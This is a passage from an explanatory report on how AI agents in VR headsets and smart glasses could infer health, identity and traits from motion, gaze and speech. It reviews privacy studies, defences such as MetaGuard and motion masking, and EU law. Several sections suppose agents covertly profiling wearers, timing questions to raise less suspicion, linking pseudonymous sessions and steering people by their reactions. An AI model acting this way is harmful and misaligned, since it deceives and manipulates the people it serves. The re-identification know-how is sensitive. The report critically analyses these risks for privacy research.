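| Slow movement | 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| The remark | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both, if unrelated | 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

A ratio of 1.5 is realistic for movement. A model that is right 60% of the time about both groups has that ratio, and the Beat Saber model was right 62% of the time about physical disability. Even with both cues, the agent would be wrong about half the people it flagged.

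Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are unrelated within each group. Tired people probably move slowly whatever the cause. Suppose that 80% of those who mention tiredness also move slowly, whether or not they have the condition. Both cues then appear together in 24% of people with the condition (0.8 × 30%) and 4% of the others (0.8 × 5%). The ratio is 24/4 = 6, the same as for the remark alone, so the probability stays at 40%. Slow movement would still give some information about people who never mention tiredness. Similar overlap may also explain why adding face tracking to body motion helped so little in the study of ten VR apps.

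An agent could also use movement to decide whom to question. In the example, 42% of users move slowly, and they include 60% of those with the condition. If the agent asked only these users, it would find about 14 people with the condition in every 100 conversations instead of 10. Asking takes an AI system almost no effort, so the main benefit would be that the agent raises less suspicion, since people in the chatbot trial disliked being asked for personal details at every turn.

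### What "those" refers to

Two cues can also reveal more together than the multiplication suggests. If a wearer in a pharmacy says "I used to take those" while glancing at a shelf, the words and the glance each reveal little alone, but together they can reveal which medicine the person took.

*Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention* (Wilson, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much gaze data helps an AI model follow a person's attention. The Meta team used about three hours of recordings of people wearing eye-tracking research glasses while they cooked, cleaned and did other tasks in a furnished apartment. They showed an image-capable version of Llama 3.2 a picture from the wearer's viewpoint, gave it a list of the visible objects, and asked which one the wearer was looking at. They did not tell the model the current gaze point, but varied how many previously viewed objects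 they named.

The model was right for 10.3% of 919 pictures when given the picture alone, and for 24.8% when also given the last six objects the wearer had looked at. In a second test, the model predicted which object the wearer was about to touch, and gaze history raised its accuracy to as much as 49.5% on 237 pictures.

The model accounts for only part of the result. When it received only a few earlier objects, simple rules that ignored the picture, such as picking the object viewed most often, did slightly better. The model overtook them at about six objects. The second test used only moments when the wearer touched something within a second, so it does not show how often the model would predict a touch that didn't happen.

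A real assistant could receive the current gaze point directly, and its accuracy would depend on the eye tracker. Objects that people looked at within two metres had an average radius of about 4 degrees, so a tracker with an error of up to 3 degrees would usually identify the right one. For objects one to two metres away, the same tracker would fail about half the time. The hidden method that estimates gaze from drawing times had a horizontal error of 4.4 degrees on the Quest Pro, so an agent relying on it would often pick a neighbouring object.

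Wilson and colleagues wanted assistants to misunderstand people less often, and they did not try to infer anything about the wearers. But an assistant that can tell which product, photograph or person a remark refers to would also learn specific facts about the speaker from vague remarks.

### Timing a question and measuring the reaction

Someone who records ordinary play often cannot tell why a player's pupils widened. An agent's software has the exact time of each question, so it can compare pupil size in the seconds before and after. It can also ask a harmless question at the same scene brightness and compare the two responses. Lie detector tests use similar comparisons, and scientists have long disputed their accuracy.

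*Examining the Role of LLM-Driven Interactions on Attention and Cognitive Engagement* (Özdel, Sarpkaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's eyes respond to what AI characters say. Nineteen people sat in a VR classroom where LLMs ran the teacher and the other students. Each attended two lessons, one on the double-slit experiment in quantum physics and one on the history of video games. In one of the lessons, the AI students asked the teacher questions after every slide.

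| Measure | Physics, no questions | Physics, with questions | Games, no questions | Games, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size relative to baseline | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Self-rated workload | 41.7 | 60.5 | 42.6 | 43.6 |

In the physics lesson, participants who heard questions also spent 72% of their fixation time on the board and the teacher, compared with 60% for those who heard none. In the video game lesson, none of these measures differed significantly. Questions therefore had a clear effect with a hard topic and almost none with an easy one, so a single reaction would be difficult for an agent to interpret.

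The evidence for individual reactions is weak. Each comparison involves two groups of about ten people, so some of the pupil difference could come from who was in which group. Other results reached statistical significance because the researchers counted thousands of separate eye movements. The average fixation in the physics lesson, for example, lasted 233 milliseconds with questions and 228 without.

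An agent can also cause an event and measure the response. In the desk-tidying task, the PersonalityScanner software sometimes disturbed the objects without warning. The researchers observed that conscientious people kept putting things back, while people only pretending to be conscientious tended to give up. The researchers do not report how often this held, but an agent might use such disturbances to test a trait that people can easily fake on a questionnaire.

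### Linking conversations to one profile

AI assistants can already store what people tell them under an account. Recognising people by their movement is useful when the account does not show who is speaking, for instance when people share a headset or someone uses a second name. Some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found conclusions about themselves that were based on another person's use of a shared account. An agent that recognised each wearer's movements could assign every remark to the right person. It could also link what someone said under a false name to the account in their real name.

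This would work best within one application, because recognising people across different applications is much less reliable.

Conversation could also narrow down who the person is. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and movement supplied about 16 in the Beat Saber study. That leaves 17 bits, or about 144,000 people. If the wearer mentions living in a city of one million, the agent gains another 13 bits, since one person in 8,000 lives there:

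33 − 16 − 13 = 4 bits

Four bits correspond to fewer than 20 people. A birthday, even without the year, provides 8.5 bits, which would usually be enough to pick out one of them.

The calculation assumes that the facts do not overlap. If the system has already used the headset's height, a wearer who states their height adds little. More seriously, the 16 bits help only if the agent's operator has movement recordings of the candidates, and nobody has recordings of 8 billion people. For most wearers, movement could show only that two sessions belong to the same unknown person.

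Unlike movement data, facts from conversation are things anyone can look up in ordinary records, such as a staff directory. Movement links a person's sessions, so a name or workplace mentioned in one session can identify the speaker in all the others.

### When more data makes a guess worse

The calculations so far assume that a model gives each cue the right weight. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding images to text helps AI models infer personal traits. They used AI models to create more than 500 fictional social media users, each with 12 known attributes and several posts with pictures. Six leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, guessed the attributes separately from text alone and from text with images. GPT-4o and a version of Qwen scored all the guesses from 0 to 100, so GPT-4o also graded its own guesses. The table gives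 averages across the six models.

| Attribute | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 93 |
| Age | 7 | 44 |
| Appearance | 4 | 29 |
| Occupation | 59 | 72 |
| Health | 35 | 43 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Location | 50 | 48 |
| Hobbies | 70 | 62 |

Images helped most with attributes that a photograph shows directly. They lowered every model's score for hobbies. Scores fell in 17 of the 72 combinations of model and attribute. Li and colleagues suggest that people often state their hobbies in text, so a picture adds little or creates ambiguity. Similarly, a weak guess from a wearer's movements could add little or create ambiguity when an agent also hears them describe their health.

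The gain for sex is partly an artefact. Guessing would be right about half the time, so an average of 19% from text means that the models often gave no usable answer. The images may have led them to answer more often as well as more accurately. The task was also simpler than it would be with real users, because each fictional user's text and pictures came from the same profile, whereas real photographs often show friends, rented cars and other people's dogs.

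Li and colleagues also compared four of the models with 20 computer science graduate students, who could use search engines and LLMs. The students took 486 minutes in total, and the models took 57 to 196. The reported average scores are 37 for the students and 47 to 54 for the models, but a plain average of the 12 attribute scores gives the models only 39 to 49. The researchers may have weighted the attributes differently or made an error. The students outscored every model on education and relationship status. The models' clearest advantage was therefore speed, which makes it practical to profile many people.

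### What people find acceptable

Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to agents in a headset. Each person read about one of 12 versions, which varied in whether the setting was virtual or mixed reality, whether the agent used simple voice commands or generative AI, and whether speech was processed on the device, on the user's own server or in a company's cloud.

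None of these differences had a statistically significant effect on acceptance or concern. On a five-point scale, concern about security and privacy averaged 3.64 when the device processed the speech and 3.76 when the cloud did. People expected to enjoy the technology (about 4.0) but were lukewarm about using it (2.8) and had little trust in it (2.7).

Participants also ranked 12 types of data from most to least worrying. A lower average rank means more concern.

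| Data type | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Location | 4.3 |
| Video | 4.5 |
| Audio | 4.9 |
| Images | 5.4 |
| Eye tracking | 5.7 |
| Brain waves | 5.8 |
| Movements | 6.6 |
| Text | 7.3 |
| Heart rate | 7.9 |
| Reaction times | 7.9 |
| State of virtual objects | 8.6 |
| Body temperature | 9.1 |

Movements and text came seventh and eighth, although movement can identify a person and text can reveal much of their life. Most participants knew that a headset setup could collect both. They may have been less aware of what someone could infer from the data, but the survey did not cover this. Participants were also judging a description, and only 190 had ever owned a headset or XR glasses. These owners were less accepting of the agents.

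People's reactions change when they see the conclusions drawn about them. The 18 ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort averaged 4.8 for conclusions rated lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise, 3.2 for intrusive but expected ones, and 1.7 for those both intrusive and surprising. Conclusions drawn from people's movements would probably surprise them more often, because they never typed or said anything about the subject.

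Who received the conclusion mattered even more. Comfort with the AI company using a conclusion to improve conversations averaged 3.8, compared with 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. The group was small and used AI heavily, so these averages may not hold for the wider public.

Giving an agent a body does not reliably put people at ease. Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) had 21 people use an LLM assistant in a VR app store, both as an avatar and as a text chat (*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*). Some found the avatar natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare at [them]".

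### Steering people in real time

An agent that can measure a person's reactions might use them to change the person's behavior as well as to learn about the person. Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who built an early augmented reality system for the US Air Force in the 1990s, makes this argument in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). Rosenberg describes a company or political group giving a conversational agent a goal, such as selling a product. The agent makes its case, measures the person's response, adjusts and tries again. He expects this to be more persuasive than a targeted advertisement, which cannot change while someone is looking at it. A human salesperson also adapts, but an AI agent could draw on a stored profile of each customer and hold millions of conversations at once.

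Research supports parts of this argument. Wen and Miller's results suggest that an agent could detect hesitation from a person's movements. The chatbot in *Power of Words* adapted its approach to each person during the conversation, but it used only text and tried to get information from people rather than change their minds.

The evidence from headsets concerns attention more than persuasion. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, had people discuss health with LLM characters in VR and measured their gaze, their opinion of the character and whether they chose a healthy snack. People tended to look longer at a character of the opposite gender, and the effect was stronger for men. The experiment varied whether the character's gender matched the participant's, but did not test a character that changed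 its arguments in response to gaze. In the virtual classroom, the AI students' questions drew more attention to the physics lesson, but test scores did not rise significantly (7.5 with questions and 6.8 without).

A direct test of Rosenberg's argument would have everyone talk to the same agent with the same goal, but randomly vary whether the agent receives their gaze and movement data. A third group could talk to an agent that receives another person's data. If that agent persuaded people as well as one that received their own data, the benefit could not come from reading their reactions. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 20% to 25%, while *PersonalityScanner* recorded 150 in all.

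## Technical limits on what an agent can learn

A headset can limit what an agent can infer by withholding some measurements, adding random noise to the measurements it sends, or replacing the wearer's way of moving in the data with an invented one. Each of these also makes applications work less well, because a game needs to know where the player's hands are, and an assistant may need to know what the wearer is looking at.

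### Keeping gaze inside the operating system

An app needs little gaze data to be controlled with the eyes. On Apple Vision Pro, the wearer looks at a button and taps two fingers together to select it. The operating system detects which button the wearer is looking at and highlights it, but the app receives only the wearer's choice. If someone reads a whole menu and picks the third item, the app receives that selection but not how long they looked at the other items.

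When a headset withholds gaze data from apps, an app cannot respond to a look alone, so a character cannot notice that the wearer is staring at it. The protection has gaps. A wearer's video-call avatar once revealed what they typed, and an app may be able to estimate gaze from how long the headset takes to draw each frame.

Meta and Google let the wearer decide whether an app receives gaze data. The permission is for a type of data, not a particular use of it. A wearer who grants it so that a character can make eye contact also gives the developer the data needed to study what holds the wearer's attention.

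What an agent can learn depends on the software that runs the app as well as on the headset. Jarin and colleagues studied data collection in 20 popular apps on Meta's Quest platform and on SteamVR, the system behind many PC games. Quest was more open about data collection and gave users more control through permissions. Few apps collected only the data they needed to function, while others collected more or lacked privacy disclosures. Someone who connects a Quest headset to a PC to play SteamVR games may therefore lose some control over their data.

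### What Google's glasses keep from Gemini

Izadi (2026) announced privacy protections for Google's Android XR glasses in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about something in view, the glasses are meant to hide bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google also does not save these images in the user's Gemini history or use them for AI training or advertising. The microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default.

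A light on Google's smart glasses shows when the wearer is taking photos or video, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers the light. Google's app store bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time or to stream live on social media. Pogorelec points out that Google describes face hiding, tamper detection and voice focus as things the glasses are designed to do, and advises testing these features before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, the glasses do not hide faces in photos and videos the wearer saves, and other apps must ask permission to use the camera.

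Most of these measures protect the people in front of the glasses. A picture of a kitchen table with every face hidden can still show a box of pills, and the wearer may reveal whose they are by asking about them. The limits on training and advertising restrict what Google does with the picture later, but Gemini still has to process both the picture and the question to answer.

### Random noise on height and reach

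For data that an app must have, such as head movement, researchers have tried adding noise. Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2023), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, built MetaGuard, a plugin for PC games that works like a browser's private mode. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals only a limited, calculable amount about a person. For any two possible heights and any height that the plugin might report, the limit is:

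P(reported height, if the player is 1.60 m) ≤ e^ε × P(same reported height, if the player is 1.75 m)

The same must hold with the two heights swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the reported height reveals nothing about the true height, and at larger values it can reveal more.

MetaGuard draws the reported height from a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at the true height, called a Laplace distribution. The chance of reporting a height *r* when the true height is *h* is proportional to:

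e^(−|r − h| / b), where b = (1.826 m − 1.496 m) / ε

The two heights in the formula are limits that the researchers took from body measurement data, and the plugin redraws any result outside them. The table shows the effect at MetaGuard's three settings, with the last two columns calculated from the formula.

| Setting | ε | Most that a reported height can favour one true height over another | Typical error for a player of 1.66 m | How much a report of 1.75 m favours a true height of 1.75 m over 1.60 m |
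|---|---|---|---|---|
| High privacy | 1 | 2.7 times | 9 cm | 1.6 times |
| Medium | 3 | 20 times | 8 cm | 4 times |
| Low privacy | 5 | 148 times | 7 cm | 10 times |

Without noise, an accurate reading of 1.75 m would practically rule out a player of 1.60 m.

If a player is 1.70 m tall and the plugin draws a height of 1.64 m, it multiplies the headset's height by 1.64/1.70, or about 0.965, throughout the session. When the player squats so that the headset is 1 m above the floor, the game receives 0.965 m, and when the headset is on the floor, it receives zero. Subtracting 6 cm instead would reveal the change, because a headset on the floor would appear to be below it. The plugin moves the hands up or down with the head, so the player's posture still looks natural.

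The plugin disguises wingspan in a similar way. If the true wingspan is 1.72 m and the plugin draws 1.80 m, it multiplies each hand's distance from the middle of the body by about 1.05. The player's hands still meet in a clap, and the full eight centimetres are added only when the arms are outstretched. The scaling also protects players in games that require that pose, like the escape room that measured its players.

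The plugin draws each number only once per session. If it drew new noise for every reading, an observer could average the noise away. At 60 readings a second, one minute of standing still would provide 3,600 readings, and their average would be off by about 1/60 of the typical error in a single reading, or little more than a millimetre.

#### How well it worked and what it cost

Nair and colleagues tested MetaGuard by replaying recordings from the museum experiment, the escape room and the study of 55,541 Beat Saber players through the plugin. Even on the low-privacy setting, it reduced the accuracy of predictions by 17% for height (to within 5 cm), 33% for wingspan (to within 7 cm), 58% for age and 74% for income. Squat depth was the hardest measurement to protect without spoiling the game.

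The players in the recordings had not used the plugin, so the test could not show whether they would have moved differently to make up for the noise. The researchers chose the values of ε by playing three games themselves, and their group included one novice and one expert. They estimate that the medium setting changes wingspan by 4.5 cm on average, and they expect players to get used to this. For games like Beat Saber, they suggest turning off the wingspan protection.

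Some protections are more awkward. The plugin sometimes mirrors a player's avatar and their view of the virtual world to hide which hand they prefer, but this makes all text appear backwards. It delays signals to hide the player's location, so that every player seems equally far from the server. It can also send readings at a standard rate of 60, 72 or 90 per second to hide the type of headset.

The mathematical guarantee weakens as the plugin covers more measurements, because their ε values add up. On the medium setting, the ε values for the eight measurements with random noise total about 14. Since e^14 is more than a million, the eight together could, in the worst case, favour one person over another by a factor of more than a million. The actual leak is probably much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

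### Why the noise does not hide a person

The MetaGuard plugin changes a player's apparent size but barely changes how they move. It does not alter rotations, so a wrist turn of 80 degrees in a third of a second stays the same after the plugin changes the player's height. Each multiplier also stays constant throughout the session, which preserves the rhythm of the movement.

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, used a neural network that summarises each second of movement and then combines 30 of these summaries. The network learns for itself what to include in each summary. They trained it on more than three hours of data from each of 500 Beat Saber players and tested it on later recordings.

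| Data given to the network | Right from one 30-second sample | Right after combining each player's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Head and both hands | 98.1% | 100% |
| Both hands | 94.8% | 100% |
| Rotation of both hands | 93.4% | 100% |
| Rotation of the left hand | 92.8% | 100% |
| One number describing how far the left hand has rotated | 84.2% | 100% |

The LightGBM method from the study of 55,541 players got 71.7% of single samples right on the same data. It had beaten neural networks in the earlier trial with 500 players, but the networks had far less data per person in that trial. The 500 players in the data used here had uploaded an average of 821 recordings each, so the result shows what is possible when an observer has watched people for a long time.

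The researchers then tested MetaGuard on 1,000 players, using 10 recordings of each for training and 10 for testing. Without protection, the new network identified 96.5% of the players. With MetaGuard, after training on data MetaGuard had altered, it still identified 96.3%, because it had learned to ignore height and arm reach and to use everything else.

### Making the data worse

A simpler idea is to make the data too crude to identify anyone, and it had some early success. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, by Nair, Miller and colleagues, reports that a team led by Moore replaced positions with velocities and cut identification from 89% to 32% on one dataset and from 42% to 13% on another. But in later work on the Half-Life: Alyx benchmark, velocities and accelerations identified players better than positions did.

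Nair and colleagues took the 500 people with the most recordings in a large public collection and degraded their data in four ways. The network again trained on 400 recordings per person. The table shows the most degraded data from which it could still identify every player after combining the samples.

| Change to the data | Most extreme level with 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to every value | Standard deviation of 2 metres |
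| Fewer readings | 1 a second |
| Rounding | To the nearest metre |
| Fewer measurements | One number for the rotation of the left hand |

Even with five metres of noise, the network identified more than 90% of the players. Much less noise than that would make an avatar useless. If other people's positions updated only once a second, users of a social platform could not keep a polite distance from each other.

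These levels are also far higher than those people have judged in tests of acceptability. Ibragimov and Ragan showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered by 1 to 11 centimetres, through added noise, smoothing or fewer readings, and asked whether they would share them. Participants' ratings of the altered recordings explained much more of the variation in acceptance than the size of the alteration in centimetres did, and prior experience with VR and privacy tools also mattered. Ibragimov and Ragan also cite an experiment with 18 people in which stronger noise harmed usability more than stronger smoothing. Average error in centimetres is therefore a poor measure of how much a protection affects its users.

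In the degradation tests, the researchers applied each change separately, so they do not know what noise and a low frame rate would do together. They also chose the people with the most data, all of whom played the same game. A fellow player with only one short recording of someone would have a much harder task.

Limiting how many readings apps receive each second could be more useful against medical inferences. A limit of 100 a second for ordinary apps would considerably weaken blood pressure estimates from headset vibrations. But the heartbeat method that used vibrations of 10 to 13 cycles a second needs only about 30 readings a second, fewer than a headset must supply for smooth graphics.

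### Noise on gaze

Adding noise to eye data does not always hide what the wearer looks at. According to the MetaGuard study, a method by John and colleagues adds random "snow" pixels to the eye camera's image. The snow hides the iris pattern, which someone could copy to impersonate the wearer, but the headset can still calculate gaze direction.

In a study of 20 people, Steil and colleagues used differential privacy to protect summaries of visual attention. A summary shows how much attention each part of a scene received, so a designer could use it to check whether visitors notice a sign, but an assistant could not use it to tell what the wearer is looking at now.

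Adding noise to a live stream of gaze directions is harder. Suppose a headset shifts every reading at random by about three degrees. People usually hold their gaze still for about a quarter of a second, and a tracker that takes 72 readings a second measures 18 of them in that time. Averaging these readings reduces the error to:

3° / √18 ≈ 0.7°

This is enough to tell which object the wearer is looking at. Averaging would not remove noise that changed slowly, but such noise would also make foveated rendering draw the wrong part of the picture sharply. Noise of any kind might better hide the fast eye movements that identify people, because each lasts only two or three readings.

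### Rewriting the movement

After showing that MetaGuard left players recognisable, Nair and colleagues proposed a method that works like a voice changer, keeping what a person does but changing how they do it. They built it in four steps, using Beat Saber recordings.

1. They trained a network to judge whether recordings of two different players came from the same map. It was right 99.4% of the time, so it had learned to recognise the action whoever performed it.
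2. They trained another network to judge whether two recordings from different maps came from the same player. It was right 92.8% of the time, so it had learned to recognise the person whatever they were doing.
3. They trained an "anonymiser" that combines a player's movement with 32 random numbers and produces altered movement. Training pushed it to keep the action the same according to the first network. It also pushed two recordings of one player to look like the same person to the second network if the random numbers matched, and like different people if they did not.
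4. They trained a last network to remove the jitter that the anonymiser adds.

The system draws the 32 numbers once at the start of a session. Other players therefore see a person move in a consistent way throughout a session, but in a different way the next day. Processing each reading takes less than a thousandth of a second, which is fast enough for live use.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 players each identification method recognised in a new session. An "unprepared" observer trained the method on normal movement, and a "prepared" observer trained it on movement altered by the same protection. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

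| Identification method | No protection | MetaGuard | Deep Motion Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unprepared | 90.3% | 57.4% | 1.5% |
| Random forest, prepared | 90.3% | 79.5% | 1.2% |
| LightGBM, unprepared | 91.0% | 67.0% | 3.1% |
| LightGBM, prepared | 91.0% | 84.3% | 3.5% |
| New neural network, unprepared | 96.5% | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| New neural network, prepared | 96.5% | 96.3% | 0.1% |

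Masking removes nearly all of the ability to identify people, although 3.7% is still 37 times better than guessing. The 0.1% figure may overstate the protection, because the researchers trained the anonymiser to fool a network of the same design as the one that produced that score. An observer with a different design might do better.

#### Whether anyone noticed

The researchers asked people online to watch sets of four Beat Saber recordings and pick the altered one, if any. They analysed 182 responses, 149 from people with at least 100 hours of play. Viewers wrongly picked an unaltered recording in 18% of cases and detected masked recordings only slightly more often. They detected MetaGuard's changes nearly three times as often as they detected masking.

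The study tested viewers, and nobody played the game while the system was altering their movements, so it does not show whether players would feel that their hands were in the wrong place. To estimate the effect on play, the researchers ran 1,000 recordings through a simulator of the game. Masking shifted the point where the sabre cut a block by about 6.5 centimetres relative to the block's centre and changed swing angles by 4 to 5 degrees. Players' scores changed by 0.7% on average. Nair and colleagues warn that such errors could be intolerable in remote medicine, the control of machinery or competitive gaming.

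The method has three further weaknesses. The researchers trained it only on Beat Saber, where everyone makes similar movements, and they do not claim that it would work elsewhere. Unlike MetaGuard, it offers no mathematical guarantee. People rarely notice the masking, but a computer can detect it almost every time, so if few people used the method, an observer could single them out as having something to hide.

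The tests also did not measure whether masking hides age, health or other traits. Nair and colleagues argue that a trait matters less if nobody can connect it to an identity. That holds for a stored profile, but an agent can act on a guess about someone's age while talking to them, without knowing who they are.

### What the tests leave out

The gaps in this work are typical of the field. Ibragimov and colleagues compared the 50 papers on defences in their September 2026 review. Half of the studies involved 61 people or fewer, and the sizes ranged from 4 to 56,082. A small study makes identification easier for the simulated observer, since picking one person out of 61 is simpler than picking one out of thousands. But it also gives the observer little data to learn from, which can make a defence look more effective than it is. The MetaGuard results show how much stronger an observer becomes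 with more data.

Of the 50 papers, 42 cover protection against recognition. Only 8 cover protection against inferring behaviour and preferences, 6 demographic traits, 6 health and bodily signals, and 1 mental states. A defence that stops recognition may still allow the other inferences, and hardly anyone has checked whether it does.

In 26 papers, the simulated observer was also naive, meaning it did not know that a defence was in use, and only 5 papers tested both a naive observer and an informed one. Against MetaGuard, the LightGBM method recognised 67% of users when it was naive and 84% when it was informed. An informed observer can also ignore a protected signal and use an unprotected one. For example, masking eye movements does little if the same app receives head movements, which are enough to recognise people.

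Defences can act before the sensor, on live data between the headset and whoever receives it, or on stored recordings. Ibragimov and colleagues found 3, 27 and 20 papers on these, respectively. Defences that act before the sensor change the body's movement or block the measurement, for example with shoes that alter the wearer's walk or a cover over the eye tracker. They can be uncomfortable and can make the headset work worse, but only they keep the data from the headset itself. Of the 30 papers on defences that act before the sensor or on live data, only 10 involved people trying the defences or judging the result.

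The choice of where to alter motion recordings can also suit a particular use. Beat Saber's leaderboards need accurate recordings to detect cheating, so Ibragimov and Ragan studied having the site check the original and publish only an altered copy. Players would have to trust the site with the original, and recordings that people had already downloaded would stay unprotected.

### What a conversational agent can still learn

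How well a defence works against an agent depends on where the agent receives its data. The table assumes that each defence works perfectly.

| Defence | Bot that joins as an ordinary user | Character built into an app | Headset maker's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered movement, from a plugin in the app | Protects | Does not protect | Does not protect |
| Altered movement, from the headset's system software | Protects | Protects | Does not protect |
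| Gaze kept inside the operating system | Protects, unless the avatar's eyes show it | Protects | Does not protect |
| Covering a sensor or moving differently | Protects | Protects | Protects |

None of these limits changes what people say. MetaGuard shifts a player's apparent height by a few centimetres, but a character can get a more exact figure from anyone who answers "How tall are you?" The escape room's colour-blindness puzzle would still work, because the spoken password reveals whether the player is colour-blind. MetaGuard can shift the pitch of a voice, which on its medium setting made guesses of gender from the voice about half as accurate, but it leaves the words unchanged.

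Speech can also undo the protection of movement. Both MetaGuard and Deep Motion Masking give a player new random numbers for each session and assume that observers cannot connect one session with the next. A player who mentions their name, their job or yesterday's conversation breaks that assumption. An agent could then average the heights from different sessions. On MetaGuard's medium setting, the typical error for a player of average height is about 8 centimetres, and after 25 sessions the error of the average would be:

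8 cm / √25 = 1.6 cm

MetaGuard lets a player keep the same false measurements in every session, so observers can't combine sessions to work out the player's true height. Observers can still recognise the player, so this suits someone who always signs in to the same account, while new false measurements each time suit someone who wants to stay anonymous. Masking may also be vulnerable to an observer who combines sessions, because an agent could collect many masked sessions from a person it knows by name and train a model to find what they have in common. Nair and colleagues did not test an observer who could do this.

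Some protections would also make an agent less useful. An assistant that hears "What are those?" needs to know what the wearer is looking at, but it does not need all of the gaze data. A tracker that takes 72 readings a second produces 43,200 in a ten-minute conversation, in which the wearer may point something out 20 times. The operating system could handle these moments as the Vision Pro handles a tap, by identifying the object and passing only a picture or a name to the assistant. The assistant would learn about the 20 objects the wearer chose to mention, but not which other objects caught their eye, how long they hesitated or how their eyes move.

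This would not hide the answer to the question itself. If "those" are sleeping pills, the assistant has to know that.

### When the agent belongs to the headset maker

An assistant from the company that makes the headset can receive motion and gaze data before any privacy software has altered it. The company also controls whether that software is switched on.

Companies often answer such concerns by processing data on the device, so that it never reaches their servers. The strongest AI models are too large to run there, and Google has offered a substitute. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) describes a cloud service with the same security and privacy assurances as processing on the device. According to TechInformed, the user's device and the server first verify each other through remote attestation, a check that the other computer is trusted. Encrypted data then goes to a sealed part of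 the server. An outside auditor has validated the initial design. The service had not reached Google's glasses by mid-November 2026, according to Pogorelec.

Both arrangements limit who can see the data, but not what the model infers from it. A model running entirely on a headset could detect that its wearer has started moving more slowly, and the maker's software could send that conclusion to a server while every recording stays on the device. Users who want to rule this out have to trust the maker or rely on someone outside the company to inspect what the software sends.

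## What the law and regulators restrict

Suppose a company runs a guide character in a social VR world. The character receives the wearer's head and hand movements, speech and, with permission, gaze. After a few visits, the company's software stores guesses that the wearer is over 70, probably has a memory problem and seems anxious. When the wearer next hesitates, the character speaks soothingly and recommends a memory supplement.

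A law could restrict the company when it collects the data, when it makes guesses from the data, or when it uses those guesses to sell something. EU law applies at all three points to some degree. In the United States, the restrictions depend mainly on where the wearer lives.

### Whether movement is biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, which includes headset telemetry as soon as the company can link it to an account. The company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a contract. It must explain what it does with the data and may keep only what it needs.

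Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which a company may not process without an exception such as the person's explicit consent. Biometric data are on the list, subject to two conditions:

- The data must result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and must allow or confirm their unique identification.
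- The company must process the data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a person.

Motion data can meet the first condition, as the Beat Saber identification study showed. But the guide character identifies the wearer from the account, so the company isn't using movement to identify anyone, and the recordings count as ordinary personal data. Article 9 would apply if the company used the recordings to find the wearer's second account, but by then it might already hold months of them.

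The law is less clear when an observer has no names at all, like the operator of a bot that records avatars on a social platform. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes need not be personal data in every case or for every person. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's proposal to write this idea into the GDPR, so that information would not be personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and wants to keep the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council and the European Parliament must still negotiate the final text.

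The bot's operator could argue that nameless movement data fall outside the law under the Commission's wording, but a recent Italian case suggests a counterargument. In September 2026, Italy's regulator fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database of about a million patients (Europrivacy, 2026). IQVIA had called the records anonymous, but each patient had a permanent code that allowed tracking over time, and the details attached to the code could single people out. A person's way of moving can work like such a code, and the operator cannot remove it by deleting the account name.

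### When a guess counts as health data

Article 9 also covers health data, whatever the company's purpose. The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly in three rulings.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put declarations naming people's spouses or partners online. The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR applied because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that Article 9 can apply even if the information revealed is incorrect and the company is not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines placed with a pharmacy through Amazon were health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else.

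On this reasoning, the stored guess that the wearer has a memory problem is health data, and Article 9 applies even if the company's model is unreliable.

Norway's regulator took a similarly broad view on 2 October 2026, when it fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million. Xandr had processed data showing that people used Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, along with their advertising IDs and IP addresses. The regulator counted this as data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on invalid consent collected by Grindr, and the regulator held that each company responsible for the data must check the consent itself. Under that rule, an advertiser that helped decide how to use the guide character's list of forgetful wearers would have to check that they had agreed, not just trust the VR company's assurance.

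The rulings leave open whether the movement recordings were already health data before the company drew its conclusion. Researchers have recovered heart rates from headset vibrations, so on a literal reading almost any detailed motion recording would qualify, and ordinary VR games would need explicit consent. But an order for medicine points to an illness much more directly than a head movement does, and none of the three rulings concerned data that only a trained model could interpret.

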